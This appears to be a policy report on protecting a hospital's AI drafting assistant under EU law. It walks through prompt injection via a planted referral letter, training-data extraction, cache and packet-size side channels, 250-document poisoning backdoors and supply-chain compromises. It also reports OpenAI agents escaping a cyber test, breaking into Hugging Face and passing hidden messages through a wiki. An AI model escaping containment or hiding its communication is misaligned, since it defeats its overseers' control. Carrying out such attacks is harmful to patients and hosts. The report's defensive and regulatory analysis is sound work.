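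The oversight rule could help the hospital more than its general wording suggests. If the seller counts the doctor's signature as protection against injection, it must build and maintain technical measures that make the doctor's check effective. For example, the seller could highlight any name in the draft other than the patient's, show the source passage beside every dose, and display the recipient's address in large type.

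The word "need" in the rule on permissions is open to interpretation. A seller could claim that its assistant needs access to the whole archive because doctors sometimes ask about several patients. If an assessor accepted this, they would certify a system in which one malicious letter can expose every patient's records. The hospital should therefore ask to see the risk assessment that ETSI requires for this permission.

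### What the CEN-CENELEC draft covers

The CEN-CENELEC draft is more explicit. It defines both direct injection, in which the attacker enters the instructions into the system, and indirect injection, in which the instructions arrive through carriers such as documents and retrieved information. A provider that follows the final standard could therefore hardly claim to be unaware of either attack.

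The requirements seem much less detailed than the definitions. Each attack listed in Article 15(5) has several subclauses of its own, but all threats to generative models share a single subclause of at most about a page. The testing clause has no heading for prompt injection, though testers could include it under adversarial or red-team testing.

The provider can close part of the gap by treating the planted letter as data poisoning, which the draft's definition allows. The leak of other patients' diagnoses is harder to classify, because the draft's examples of confidentiality attacks cover training data, model parameters and system prompts, but not a customer's stored documents. The definition is broad enough to include those documents, but a provider that read it narrowly might never test for the leak that worries the hospital most.

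More detail would not necessarily have helped. A standard that prescribed spotlighting or one of the detectors Nasr and colleagues tested would have required providers to use a broken defence. A standard can instead specify the outcome a provider must prevent and how to test for it, and leave the choice of technique open.

### A requirement that a tester could check

Some outcomes are under the control of ordinary software and others depend on the model, so a useful requirement would treat them differently. For the hospital's assistant it might read as follows:

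1. **Fixed limits:** whatever text the model reads, the assistant must not retrieve another patient's letters, load outside images or links, or address a draft to anyone who is not in the hospital's directory. The tester replaces the model with a program that attempts all of these things. A single success is a failure.
2. **Measured resistance:** for harm that software cannot rule out, such as a false finding in a draft, testers who know the defences choose 50 scenarios and make 100 attempts at each. The provider reports the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one did, using the settings of the live service.
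3. **Repetition:** the provider repeats the tests after any change to the model, the system prompt or the search software. It includes new attacks each time and counts variations of one attack as one.

Replacing the model in the first test simulates an attack that has already succeeded, so testers don't have to guess how clever an attacker might be. The test also needs little repetition because its result does not depend on chance. The second test would take 5,000 runs, which software can do overnight, plus some days of work by human testers. Small sellers may object to the cost, but they could share it if several hospitals accepted the same results for the same configuration.

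The requirement still leaves the customer to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If attackers could place a false finding in a draft in three of the 50 scenarios, a hospital might accept that risk for letters that a doctor checks against the archive, but reject it for an assistant that updates medication lists by itself.

### The letter arrives

Suppose the hospital has required its seller to meet these terms, and the referral letter with the hidden line arrives in the post. The screening software checks for text that a human reader can't see, so it would probably catch tiny white type. A more skilled attacker would write the instruction in ordinary print, as a polite request for "comparable recent cases", and the letter would get past the screening and into the retrieval store.

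Weeks later, a doctor asks the model to draft a reply. Even if the model follows the attacker's request, the search function returns only the letters of the patient named in the referral, so the draft contains no other patient's diagnosis. The software looks up the supposed practice's address in the directory, finds no entry, and asks the doctor to confirm the sender by phone, at which point the attack fails.

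If the attacker instead forges the letterhead of a real practice and includes a false allergy, the address check passes and the draft may repeat the allergy. The doctor's best chance of catching the error is the source passage beside the draft, which shows that only one letter in ten years of records mentions the allergy. If she misses it, the hospital depends on the seller's logs to find every draft that used the passage. The seller should therefore record which passages went into each draft, which ETSI's general duty to log system actions does not explicitly require.

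## What can leak or be corrupted without a break-in?

A hosted AI service can expose patient data even if nobody breaks into its servers or hides an instruction in a letter. The model may repeat letters it was trained on, and response times or the sizes of encrypted packets can reveal what someone asked. A supplier can also deliver a model or software that an attacker has already corrupted. A service could have all these weaknesses and still hold an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and a favourable C5 report.

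### Letters stored in the weights

A model has memorised a text if its weights encode the text so closely that the model gives it a very high probability, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026). Models memorise only part of their training data. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes the usual test. The tester enters the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from the training data, and the extraction succeeds if the model produces the other 50 word for word.

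Using only prompts, researchers have extracted hundreds of training passages, some rare and sensitive. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarises this work and reports that memorisation increases with model size and with repetition in the training data. Safety training does not reliably prevent extraction. For example, earlier versions of ChatGPT reproduced training data when given simple, repetitive prompts.

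Fine-tuning on a customer's records raises the risk. The seller trains on perhaps 10,000 letters and may go through them several times. Medical letters also begin predictably, so a user who types the usual opening with a patient's name and date of birth gives the model much the same prompt as the tester's first 50 tokens. The model might then continue with the diagnosis, and the retrieval store's access rules would not block it.

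A model can also reveal whose letters it learned from without repeating any of them. In membership inference, an attacker typically checks whether the model gives a text a higher probability than comparable texts it has never seen. If the seller had used letters from a cancer ward, a positive result would suggest that the patient had cancer. The attack is harder against a service that returns only text, without probabilities. Attackers also use membership inference to extract text, by having the model generate many samples and discarding those that probably contain nothing memorised, as *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) explains.

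Tests for memorisation can easily mislead. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) warns that capable models copy text that is already in the prompt, at about the same rate whether or not they trained on it. The hospital's assistant adds passages from real letters to its prompts, so testers have to disconnect the retrieval store first. They also need a comparison group of similar letters that the seller held back from training. If the model completes 30 of 1,000 training letters and 4 of 1,000 held-back letters, it must have produced those 4 from general medical phrasing, so memorisation probably explains about 26 of the 30.

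### Limiting what one letter can change

Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on both kinds of leak. A training procedure *M* has this property if, for any two training sets *D* and *D′* that differ by one letter, and any set *S* of models it might produce:

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one letter can change the probability of any result, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for exceptions.

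Suppose δ is zero, and an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular letter was in the training set. Studying the model can raise that estimate to at most 52.5% if ε is 0.1, 73% if ε is 1, and 99.97% if ε is 8. A supplier's claim to use differential privacy therefore means little without the value of ε and whether it applies to each letter or each patient. For a patient with 20 letters, an ε of 0.1 per letter adds up to 2, and the attacker's estimate that the patient's letters were used could reach 88%.

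The training software typically achieves such a limit by calculating each letter's effect on the weights separately, capping it and adding random noise. This takes more computing, and the noise can make the drafts worse, especially if the training set is small. The model should still learn house style comparatively well because thousands of letters share it, but the noise should hide the details of one patient's rare disease.

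Article 15(5) of the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to address attacks that extract secrets, and ETSI advises developers to include membership inference in their threat analysis. A certified service could still leak, because neither text sets a limit on how many letters a model may reveal. Defences exist, including not fine-tuning on real letters, but there is no agreed test for leaks with a comparison group and a result that customers can see.

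### Answers that arrive too quickly

A server answers sooner if it can reuse calculations cached from an earlier prompt. If customers share the cache, one of them can infer from a fast answer that another recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. Encrypting the cache doesn't prevent this, because the attacker only measures response time.

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. The researchers sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters from one account, then sent a prompt with the same first 95% from another account and measured the time until the first token of the answer. They compared 250 such measurements with 250 for entirely new prompts, and counted only differences that chance would produce less than once in 100 million tests. They found caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache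 between unrelated customers.

The seven included OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure, but only for an embedding model, the kind a retrieval store needs. OpenAI's chat model shared its cache only within an organisation, as described in its documentation. A hospital using both models would therefore have exposed more by uploading its archive to the embedding model than by sending its doctors' questions to the chat model.

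Gu and colleagues tried to reconstruct prompts one token at a time, which would let an attacker read other customers' prompts, but they failed. A single wrong guess ends the match, and each attempt adds the attacker's own guess to the cache, which spoils the next measurement. Short prompts gave no usable signal.

The researchers point out that standard forms may be easier to attack. If a patient's name is near the top of a long form, a wrong name ends the match there, but the right name lets the printed text below it match as well. That could make a measurable time difference, so an attacker with a short list of names might find out which of them the hospital had sent.

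Gu and colleagues notified the providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes, such as separating the caches of different organisations. That separation works only if each customer has its own account. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested three providers in late 2025, directly and through OpenRouter, a gateway that by default forwards its users' requests under its own credentials.

| Provider | Separate accounts, direct access | Separate OpenRouter users, shared credentials | Separate OpenRouter users, own credentials |
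|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | No sharing found | Shared cache in 100% of requests | No sharing found |
| Fireworks | No sharing found | Sharing detected from response times | No sharing found |
| OpenAI | No sharing found | Shared cache in 4.8% of requests | No sharing found |

Responses from Groq and OpenAI included the number of tokens that had come from the cache, so an attacker would not have needed to time the responses.

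If the seller of the hospital's assistant sends every clinic's questions to the cloud host under one API key, it is in the same position as OpenRouter. The host would treat the clinics as a single customer and let them share a cache. The seller could prevent this by giving each clinic its own credentials at the host. Gu and colleagues expect separate caches to keep much of the speed gain, since different users seldom send long prompts that begin the same way.

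ISO/IEC 27017 and C5 both require a host to keep its tenants apart. Here the tenant is the seller, and the clinics are the seller's customers, so the host could pass either audit without keeping the clinics apart. Neither standard explicitly requires cached data to be kept separate between the seller's own customers. A defence exists, and Gu and colleagues paid less than $9 for their most expensive test of a chat model.

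### What packet sizes reveal

Many assistants display an answer as the model writes it, sending each token or small group of tokens in its own packet. The usual encryption hides the text but adds only a constant number of bytes to its length. A packet containing "anticoagulant" is therefore ten bytes larger than one containing "yes". Anyone who can watch the connection, such as an internet provider or someone on the same wireless network, can see the difference.

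In *Whisper Leak*, a Microsoft study, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether such patterns reveal the subject of a conversation. They wrote 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering and sent each one 100 times to 28 hosted models. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions, recorded the size and timing of the encrypted packets, and trained software to recognise the target subject. They then tested the software on 20 versions it had not seen.

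The score is the average share of alarms that are correct as the software becomes more sensitive, so guessing would score about 50%. The best attack scored over 97% against 17 of the models, including several from OpenAI and Mistral. Scores against models from Google and Amazon were between 71% and 84%.

A sensitive subject is much rarer in real traffic than in this test. McDonald and Bar Or projected that, with one money-laundering question among 10,000 others, an attacker could find 5 to 20% of the target conversations on those 17 models without any false alarms. They rightly advise caution about this figure. Zero false alarms among 11,716 background questions is statistically compatible with a true rate of one in about 3,900. At that rate, an attacker who found a fifth of the target conversations would raise about 13 false alarms for every correct one. However, an attacker could watch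 the same person for weeks and combine the results.

The study tested three defences on GPT-4o mini, a model on which they worked less well than on most others.

| Defence | How it works | Attack score before | Attack score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Adds text of random length to each packet | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Batching | Sends five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Injection | Mixes in fake packets, at two to three times the traffic | 98.1% | 93.3% |

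OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft chose random padding. McDonald and Bar Or believe padding probably removes the practical risk from current techniques, though with a score of 92.9%, better techniques might still work. Some providers declined to make changes, and several never replied.

The danger to the hospital's patients is limited, because an observer who learns that someone in a building with 300 doctors asked about HIV doesn't learn which patient it concerned. A doctor working alone from home is easier to connect with a patient. The seller could hide most of the pattern by sending each finished draft in one piece, padded to a standard size, though the total time would still roughly reveal the draft's length. The doctor would wait a few seconds longer, but she has to read the whole draft before signing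 it.

An auditor who checks encryption in transit will find it working correctly even on a service that leaks information through the size and timing of its encrypted traffic. The main gap is that the general certificates require encryption but don't require providers to disguise that size and timing. Imperfect defences are available, and testers can use the code that McDonald and Bar Or have published.

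### 250 documents among 260 billion tokens

Data poisoning can give a model a backdoor, meaning harmful behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned samples an attacker needs stays nearly the same as the training data grows. Researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

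Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data of about 260 billion tokens.

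Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They taught a model to refuse harmful requests unless the request ended with a trigger. The number of poisoned examples they needed changed little when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

Souly and colleagues tested a behaviour that is simple to learn, writing gibberish, on models smaller than the leading commercial ones. They did not test whether a backdoor planted at the start of training survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Results from 2026 studies differ on this, partly because the researchers planted the backdoor at different stages.

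In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), a backdoor survived all the later training in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The poisoned models performed about as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks and almost never showed the malicious behaviour without the trigger. But the researchers poisoned 0.1% of the data. That share of the largest training set used by Souly and colleagues would be 260 million tokens, about 620 times as many as their 250 documents contained. The study shows that a backdoor can persist through later training, but not that one planted with only 250 documents would.

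*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) planted a backdoor during fine-tuning. Poisoning 90 of 4,500 examples of refusals (2%) made the attack succeed over 90% of the time. Training the model afterward on clean examples of preferred answers disabled the backdoor.

This does little to protect the hospital, because the seller fine-tunes the model on the hospital's letters after the model maker has finished training it. If an employee planted poisoned letters in that set, there would be no later training to remove the backdoor.

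Adding more clean letters could even help the attacker. In one experiment in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), the poisoned examples were lists of numbers meant to make a model answer in German when it saw the trigger. A model trained only on these lists never did so, but mixing in clean lists of the same kind created the backdoor. The model may need clean examples for contrast to connect the behaviour with the trigger. A seller that tested a suspicious batch of letters by itself could therefore find nothing wrong with it.

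Article 15(5) and the CEN-CENELEC draft both cover poisoning, but neither can make up for the lack of a dependable defence. Testers can't try every possible trigger phrase, and a model with a backdoor scores normally on ordinary benchmarks. Until better methods exist, the seller's best protection is to record where each training letter came from, limit who can add letters, and restrict what the model could do if someone triggered a backdoor.

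### Malware in model files

A corrupted model file can attack the computer that loads it. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes five such files on Hugging Face, a public library of models, which users had downloaded 2,428 times by 27 November. The attackers used the template, a small script in the file that the software applies to every prompt. Two of the files contained Windows malware after the weights, in a part that model software never reads. An update to the template on 26 November made the models begin every reply with a command to unpack and run the malware.

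Comparing hashes would not have revealed the malware in these files, because the account that published them had put it there. A cloud host that offers public models should take them from their original developers, keep the exact version it has examined, and run them on servers that can't reach the internet.

### A signed release that stole passwords

LiteLLM is an open-source program that lets an application send requests to many model providers through one interface. It had over 95 million downloads a month in March 2026, according to *Malicious LiteLLM versions linked to TeamPCP supply chain attack* (Paganini, 2026). A server that runs it often stores API keys for several providers, which makes it an attractive target, and attackers corrupted it twice in 2026.

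On 24 March, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM that collected passwords and cloud credentials. The versions were online for about 40 minutes. LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) traced the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used and that attackers had compromised first.

In the second attack, on 21 October, attackers used a leaked master key that nobody had revoked to steal access tokens for GitHub, where LiteLLM keeps its code (The Hacker News, *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens*, 2026). With such tokens, they could both submit and approve a release (Arghire, *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*, 2026). The company's own systems then "built, signed and published" the malware (LiteLLM, 2026). Its private release for enterprise customers was unaffected.

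A routine update could bring the malware into companies that used LiteLLM without anyone breaking into their systems. Checking the signature would not have stopped it, because the container signatures that C5:2026 requires reveal only changes made after signing. In October, the malware was already in the release when LiteLLM's systems signed it.

In March, LiteLLM also advertised the usual audit documents, a SOC 2 Type 2 report and an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, according to TechInformed. It had used Delve, the compliance company accused of fabricating evidence, for its earlier certification work. Delve denies issuing fake reports. LiteLLM then began recertification with another company and announced an updated SOC 2 Type 2 report on 8 September, six weeks before the second attack. The announcement, *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*, gives no scope or dates, so it doesn't show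 whether the auditor examined the release system or the handling of old keys.

Existing rules address this kind of attack. NIS2 covers supply chain security, and C5:2026 requires cloud providers to approve updates from component suppliers. The weak point is the audit of that approval, because auditors could accept a signature check as evidence, and the October release would have passed one. Auditors could test approval better by giving the provider a harmless but suspicious update with a valid signature and seeing whether anyone stops it.

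A seller that waited three days before installing new versions would also have avoided both attacks, since LiteLLM withdrew the October release the same day. The seller would need an exception for urgent repairs, such as the one LiteLLM announced on 1 June for a flaw that let attackers bypass the login. It could first install these on an isolated copy of the assistant, with invented letters and worthless API keys, and watch for connections to unknown addresses before using them with patients' data.

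## Who must be told when an AI service is breached?

If a hospital's AI assistant leaks patients' diagnoses, the hospital normally has 72 hours to tell its data protection authority, and the assistant's seller may have only 24 hours to warn the national cybersecurity authority. If a model breaks into another company's systems during a test, it is disputed whether EU law requires its maker to report anything.

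### Six sets of deadlines

The table gives the rules as of December 2026.

| Law | Trigger | Who reports | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 33 and 34 | Personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Controller; a processor tells the controller | Data protection authority; also the people affected if the risk is high | Authority: 72 hours after becoming aware; others: without undue delay |
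| NIS2, Article 23 | Significant incident | The organisation covered | National authority or incident response team | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month after that |
| DORA, Article 19 | Major technology incident | Financial firm | Financial supervisor | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and at most 24 hours after becoming aware; update 72 hours later; final report within another month |
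| CRA, Article 14 | Actively exploited vulnerability, or severe incident affecting a product's security | Manufacturer | National response team and ENISA; also affected users | 24 hours, then 72 hours; final report 14 days after a fix is available, or a month after notifying an incident |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | Provider of the system | Market surveillance authority where it happened | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disrupted critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
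| AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | Model maker | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Law: without undue delay. Code: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

Article 73 of the AI Act should have no practical effect before December 2027, because it covers only high-risk systems and the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for those systems. The European Commission's page on its draft guidance for Article 73 still gives the old date, August 2026.

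The laws differ more in what triggers notification than in their deadlines. Under the GDPR, a single letter sent to the wrong doctor is a breach. NIS2 requires notification only for incidents that cause or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others. For cloud providers, Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 adds more specific triggers, including an outage of more than 30 minutes and any suspected malicious act that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or authenticity of data in the service, however few customers it affects.

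The AI Act sets the highest threshold for reporting. An incident counts as serious only if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague, and that industry has widely criticised the resulting confusion.

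### One leak, from Tuesday to Friday

Suppose the seller never limited the assistant to one patient's letters. The assistant followed the hidden instruction in the referral letter and drafted a reply containing 12 other patients' diagnoses. A doctor signed it, and the diagnoses went to the attacker. A week later, an engineer at the seller finds the reply in the logs. Doctors use the assistant only through a browser, and the seller is large enough to fall under NIS2.

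| Time | Hours since discovery | What happens or falls due |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 10:00 | 0 | The engineer finds the reply. The seller's NIS2 deadlines start. It switches off the assistant and saves the logs |
| Tuesday, 13:00 | 3 | The seller phones the hospital, whose own deadlines start |
| Wednesday, 10:00 | 24 | The seller's early warning to the German BSI, including whether it suspects an attack |
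| Wednesday, 13:00 | 27 | The hospital's early warning to the BSI, if it considers the incident significant |
| Thursday | About 48 | The hospital writes to the 12 patients. The law sets no exact hour |
| Friday, 10:00 | 72 | The seller's NIS2 notification, with a first assessment of severity |
| Friday, 13:00 | 75 | The hospital's notifications to the data protection authority and the BSI |
| A month after each NIS2 notification | | Final reports from the seller and the hospital |

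The hospital's 72 hours start with the seller's phone call, because EU data protection authorities normally treat a controller as aware of a breach once its processor has reported it. The GDPR sets no deadline in hours for that call. If the seller waited two days, patients would lose that time to prepare for blackmail or warn their families. The hospital should set a limit in the contract, perhaps four hours, and require the seller to agree a shorter one with the cloud host, since news of a leak at the host would have to pass through both companies before reaching the hospital.

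The seller has little choice about reporting under NIS2, because a suspected attacker compromised the confidentiality of data in its cloud service. The hospital has to judge whether exposing 12 diagnoses counts as considerable damage. It probably does if one of them is HIV, and a cautious hospital would report either way. If it does report, the two organisations will have sent five reports to authorities by Friday afternoon, four of them to the BSI about the same letter. The final reports bring the total to seven.

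The GDPR allows the hospital to supply information in stages, so it can report the 12 known patients by Friday and add others later if it finds more in the logs. It must tell the patients in plain language what happened, what the consequences could be and what it is doing about them.

Other facts would add more duties:

- **An app or plug-in:** the CRA would apply to the seller as a manufacturer. The missing limit on searches is arguably a vulnerability that someone has actively exploited, so the seller would owe a further warning by Wednesday at 10:00, a notification by Friday and a final report after the repair.
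- **A bank as the customer:** if the bank heard at 13:00 and classified the incident as major at 15:00, its first report would be due by 19:00 the same day.
- **A high-risk assistant:** once the high-risk rules apply, the seller might have 15 days to report a breach of duties protecting fundamental rights, which include data protection. The hospital would have to inform the seller immediately if it discovered the incident first.

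Article 55 could also require the model maker to report the leak if its model is among the most capable. Under the Code, the maker would have up to 15 days to report if the leak counted as a breach of fundamental-rights duties. It could argue that the seller's loose permissions caused the harm. But the maker may never learn of the leak, because it doesn't see the hospital's logs and depends on the seller to tell it.

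### The same letter with nothing leaked

Suppose the search function returns only the patient's letters. The model follows the hidden line but finds no other diagnoses to include, and the doctor notices the strange draft and deletes it.

Most of the reporting duties don't apply. Nobody outside the hospital received personal data, so there is no leak to report to the data protection authority or to patients. The hospital suffered no disruption or damage that would make the incident significant under NIS2, though it may report a near miss voluntarily. Articles 55 and 73 of the AI Act don't apply either, because nothing serious resulted.

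The seller might still have to report the attack under two laws. The forged letter arguably compromises the authenticity of data in the retrieval store, which could be a significant incident under a literal reading of the rules for cloud providers, even though no data left the service. If the seller supplies a plug-in, it might also have to report an exploited vulnerability under the CRA, whether or not the attack caused harm. The seller could argue that its defences worked as designed and that a model's tendency to follow hidden instructions is a known property of the technology. Neither law specifies how to treat an injection that succeeds against the model but has no further effect.

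Other clinics that use the same assistant may therefore never hear about the letter. NIS2 requires companies to tell customers how to protect themselves from a significant cyber threat, but the seller could reasonably doubt that one failed letter is such a threat.

### The proposed single reporting point

Under the Commission's pending data omnibus, ENISA would run a single entry point for incident reports. The proposal would also extend the GDPR's deadline for reporting a breach to the authority from 72 to 96 hours, and require that report only if the risk to people is high.

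The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and the proposal now goes to negotiations with the European Parliament, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Their position includes a new approach to reporting cybersecurity and data incidents (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). No obligation has changed yet (Diario Sabemos, *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD*, 2026), so the hospital and the seller still have to report separately under each law.

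The Commission's proposed single entry point would save organisations from finding the right form and portal for each authority. It would cover reports under NIS2, the GDPR and DORA, among others, but not reports of serious incidents under the AI Act. Unless lawmakers also align the reporting triggers and deadlines, organisations would still have to work out which laws apply and meet the shortest deadline.

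### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well agents built on two of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The agents left their isolated test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, the public library of models, to get the answers to the test. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) calls it the first known autonomous cyber incident by systems not yet available to the public.

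Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It disclosed the attack on 16 July and said it had told law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that OpenAI said it learned of the problem only after this disclosure. OpenAI announced its models' role on 21 July.

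The incident also affected four other platforms, according to a machine-written summary, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026). An earlier machine-written summary, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), states that nobody stole customer data. HSF Kramer concludes that a breach can be reportable without a human attacker, so Hugging Face would have had the usual GDPR duties if the agents had reached personal data.

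According to Commission officials quoted in a news report carried by Euronext, OpenAI informed the Commission before making its incident public, as did Anthropic, whose Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during tests. OpenAI also reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office under the AI Act. The Commission has had a template for such reports since November 2025. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

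### Why a similar case might go unreported

In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, published in the legal magazine *Lawfare*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident but might not require reports of future incidents. Other analyses identify three gaps that could exempt future incidents.

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, from the European think tank cep, argues that this probably put the Hugging Face case outside the reporting duty, since the test was internal and the affected model unreleased. But the European DIGITAL SME Alliance points out that the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe. A case involving only unreleased models would be easier to keep outside the Act. The exemption does not cover testing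 in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this applies to a model that escapes from a laboratory test into real systems.

The Code's reporting deadlines also depend on whether an incident caused harm. OpenAI's agents used a dormant German-language wiki for two months to pass messages to one another, writing about 18,000 posts. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, nothing was stolen and nobody has demonstrated measurable damage, so none of the deadlines clearly applied. The Next Web says the Commission confirmed receiving a report from OpenAI, but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, says OpenAI had not reported the incident.

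American laws have the same weakness. In an earlier *Lawfare* article, Arnold and Llerena found that three of the four reportable categories in the California, New York and Illinois laws require actual harm. The fourth covers a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The company has to report only if this happened, but a regulator may need a detailed report to decide whether it did. California officials later said the Hugging Face case did not meet their state's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

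The third gap is detection, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. Outside researchers discovered the wiki and found that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a public software registry, in May. Euractiv reports that OpenAI had filed no formal report on RubyGems. OpenAI said its agents had done harmless tasks there and collected public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had looked for security flaws to exploit. GovAI adds that the EU rules do not require an independent investigation after a company reports an incident.

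### The Commission's questions

The Commission can also ask for information without waiting for a report, and it first used this power in August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked makers of the most advanced models how they stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. A company that ignores a request can receive another, and then a fine if it still doesn't answer.

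The Commission did not name the recipients at first. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). Ana Maria Constantin reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) that both American companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found the documents insufficient. One of the office's questions was whether models run in environments they can't escape from.

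In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The question about the number of incidents suggests that the Commission does not believe the reports it has received cover every incident.

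Neither company has been fined. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Commission takes that view, the companies will probably rely on the research exemption, and the dispute could produce the first authoritative interpretation of that exemption.

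### Too many reports and too few

Staff responding to the hospital's leak have good reason to complain about paperwork. Between Tuesday and Friday they have to find the other affected drafts, repair the search function and answer patients' calls, and they are also the people who know the facts needed for five reports. Arnold and Llerena suggest that authorities accept a simple notice when fast reporting would interfere with the response, and ask for details after the company has resolved the incident. NIS2's early warning already works roughly this way.

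The lack of reports about model failures is the more serious problem, because regulators have to learn about escaped agents from victims and researchers. But a duty to report every odd behaviour would overwhelm regulators. Check Point detected injection attempts in almost 1% of prompts. At that rate, the hospital's 3,000 questions a day would produce about 30 reports, nearly all about failed attempts. A summary of such attempts every few months would be more useful.

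The two complaints mostly concern different companies. Hospitals, sellers and cloud hosts send most of the overlapping reports, while only a few companies make models capable of breaking out of a test and into someone else's systems. The EU could therefore merge the hospital's forms and still require those few companies to report any such escape, even if it caused no damage and the model was not on sale. Arnold and Llerena favour reporting model theft and loss of control even when no harm results. They also warn that companies might test less thoroughly if only tests produced reportable findings, and propose minimum testing requirements to prevent this.

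Until the law changes, the hospital can use its contract to set reporting duties. Besides the four-hour limit for leaks, it could require the seller to report each month how many injections fooled the model, including those that other defences stopped, and to warn it quickly when a letter sent to another clinic fools the model. It could also ask the seller to get the same commitment from the model maker, so that doctors don't first learn from the news that the model drafting their letters has a new weakness.
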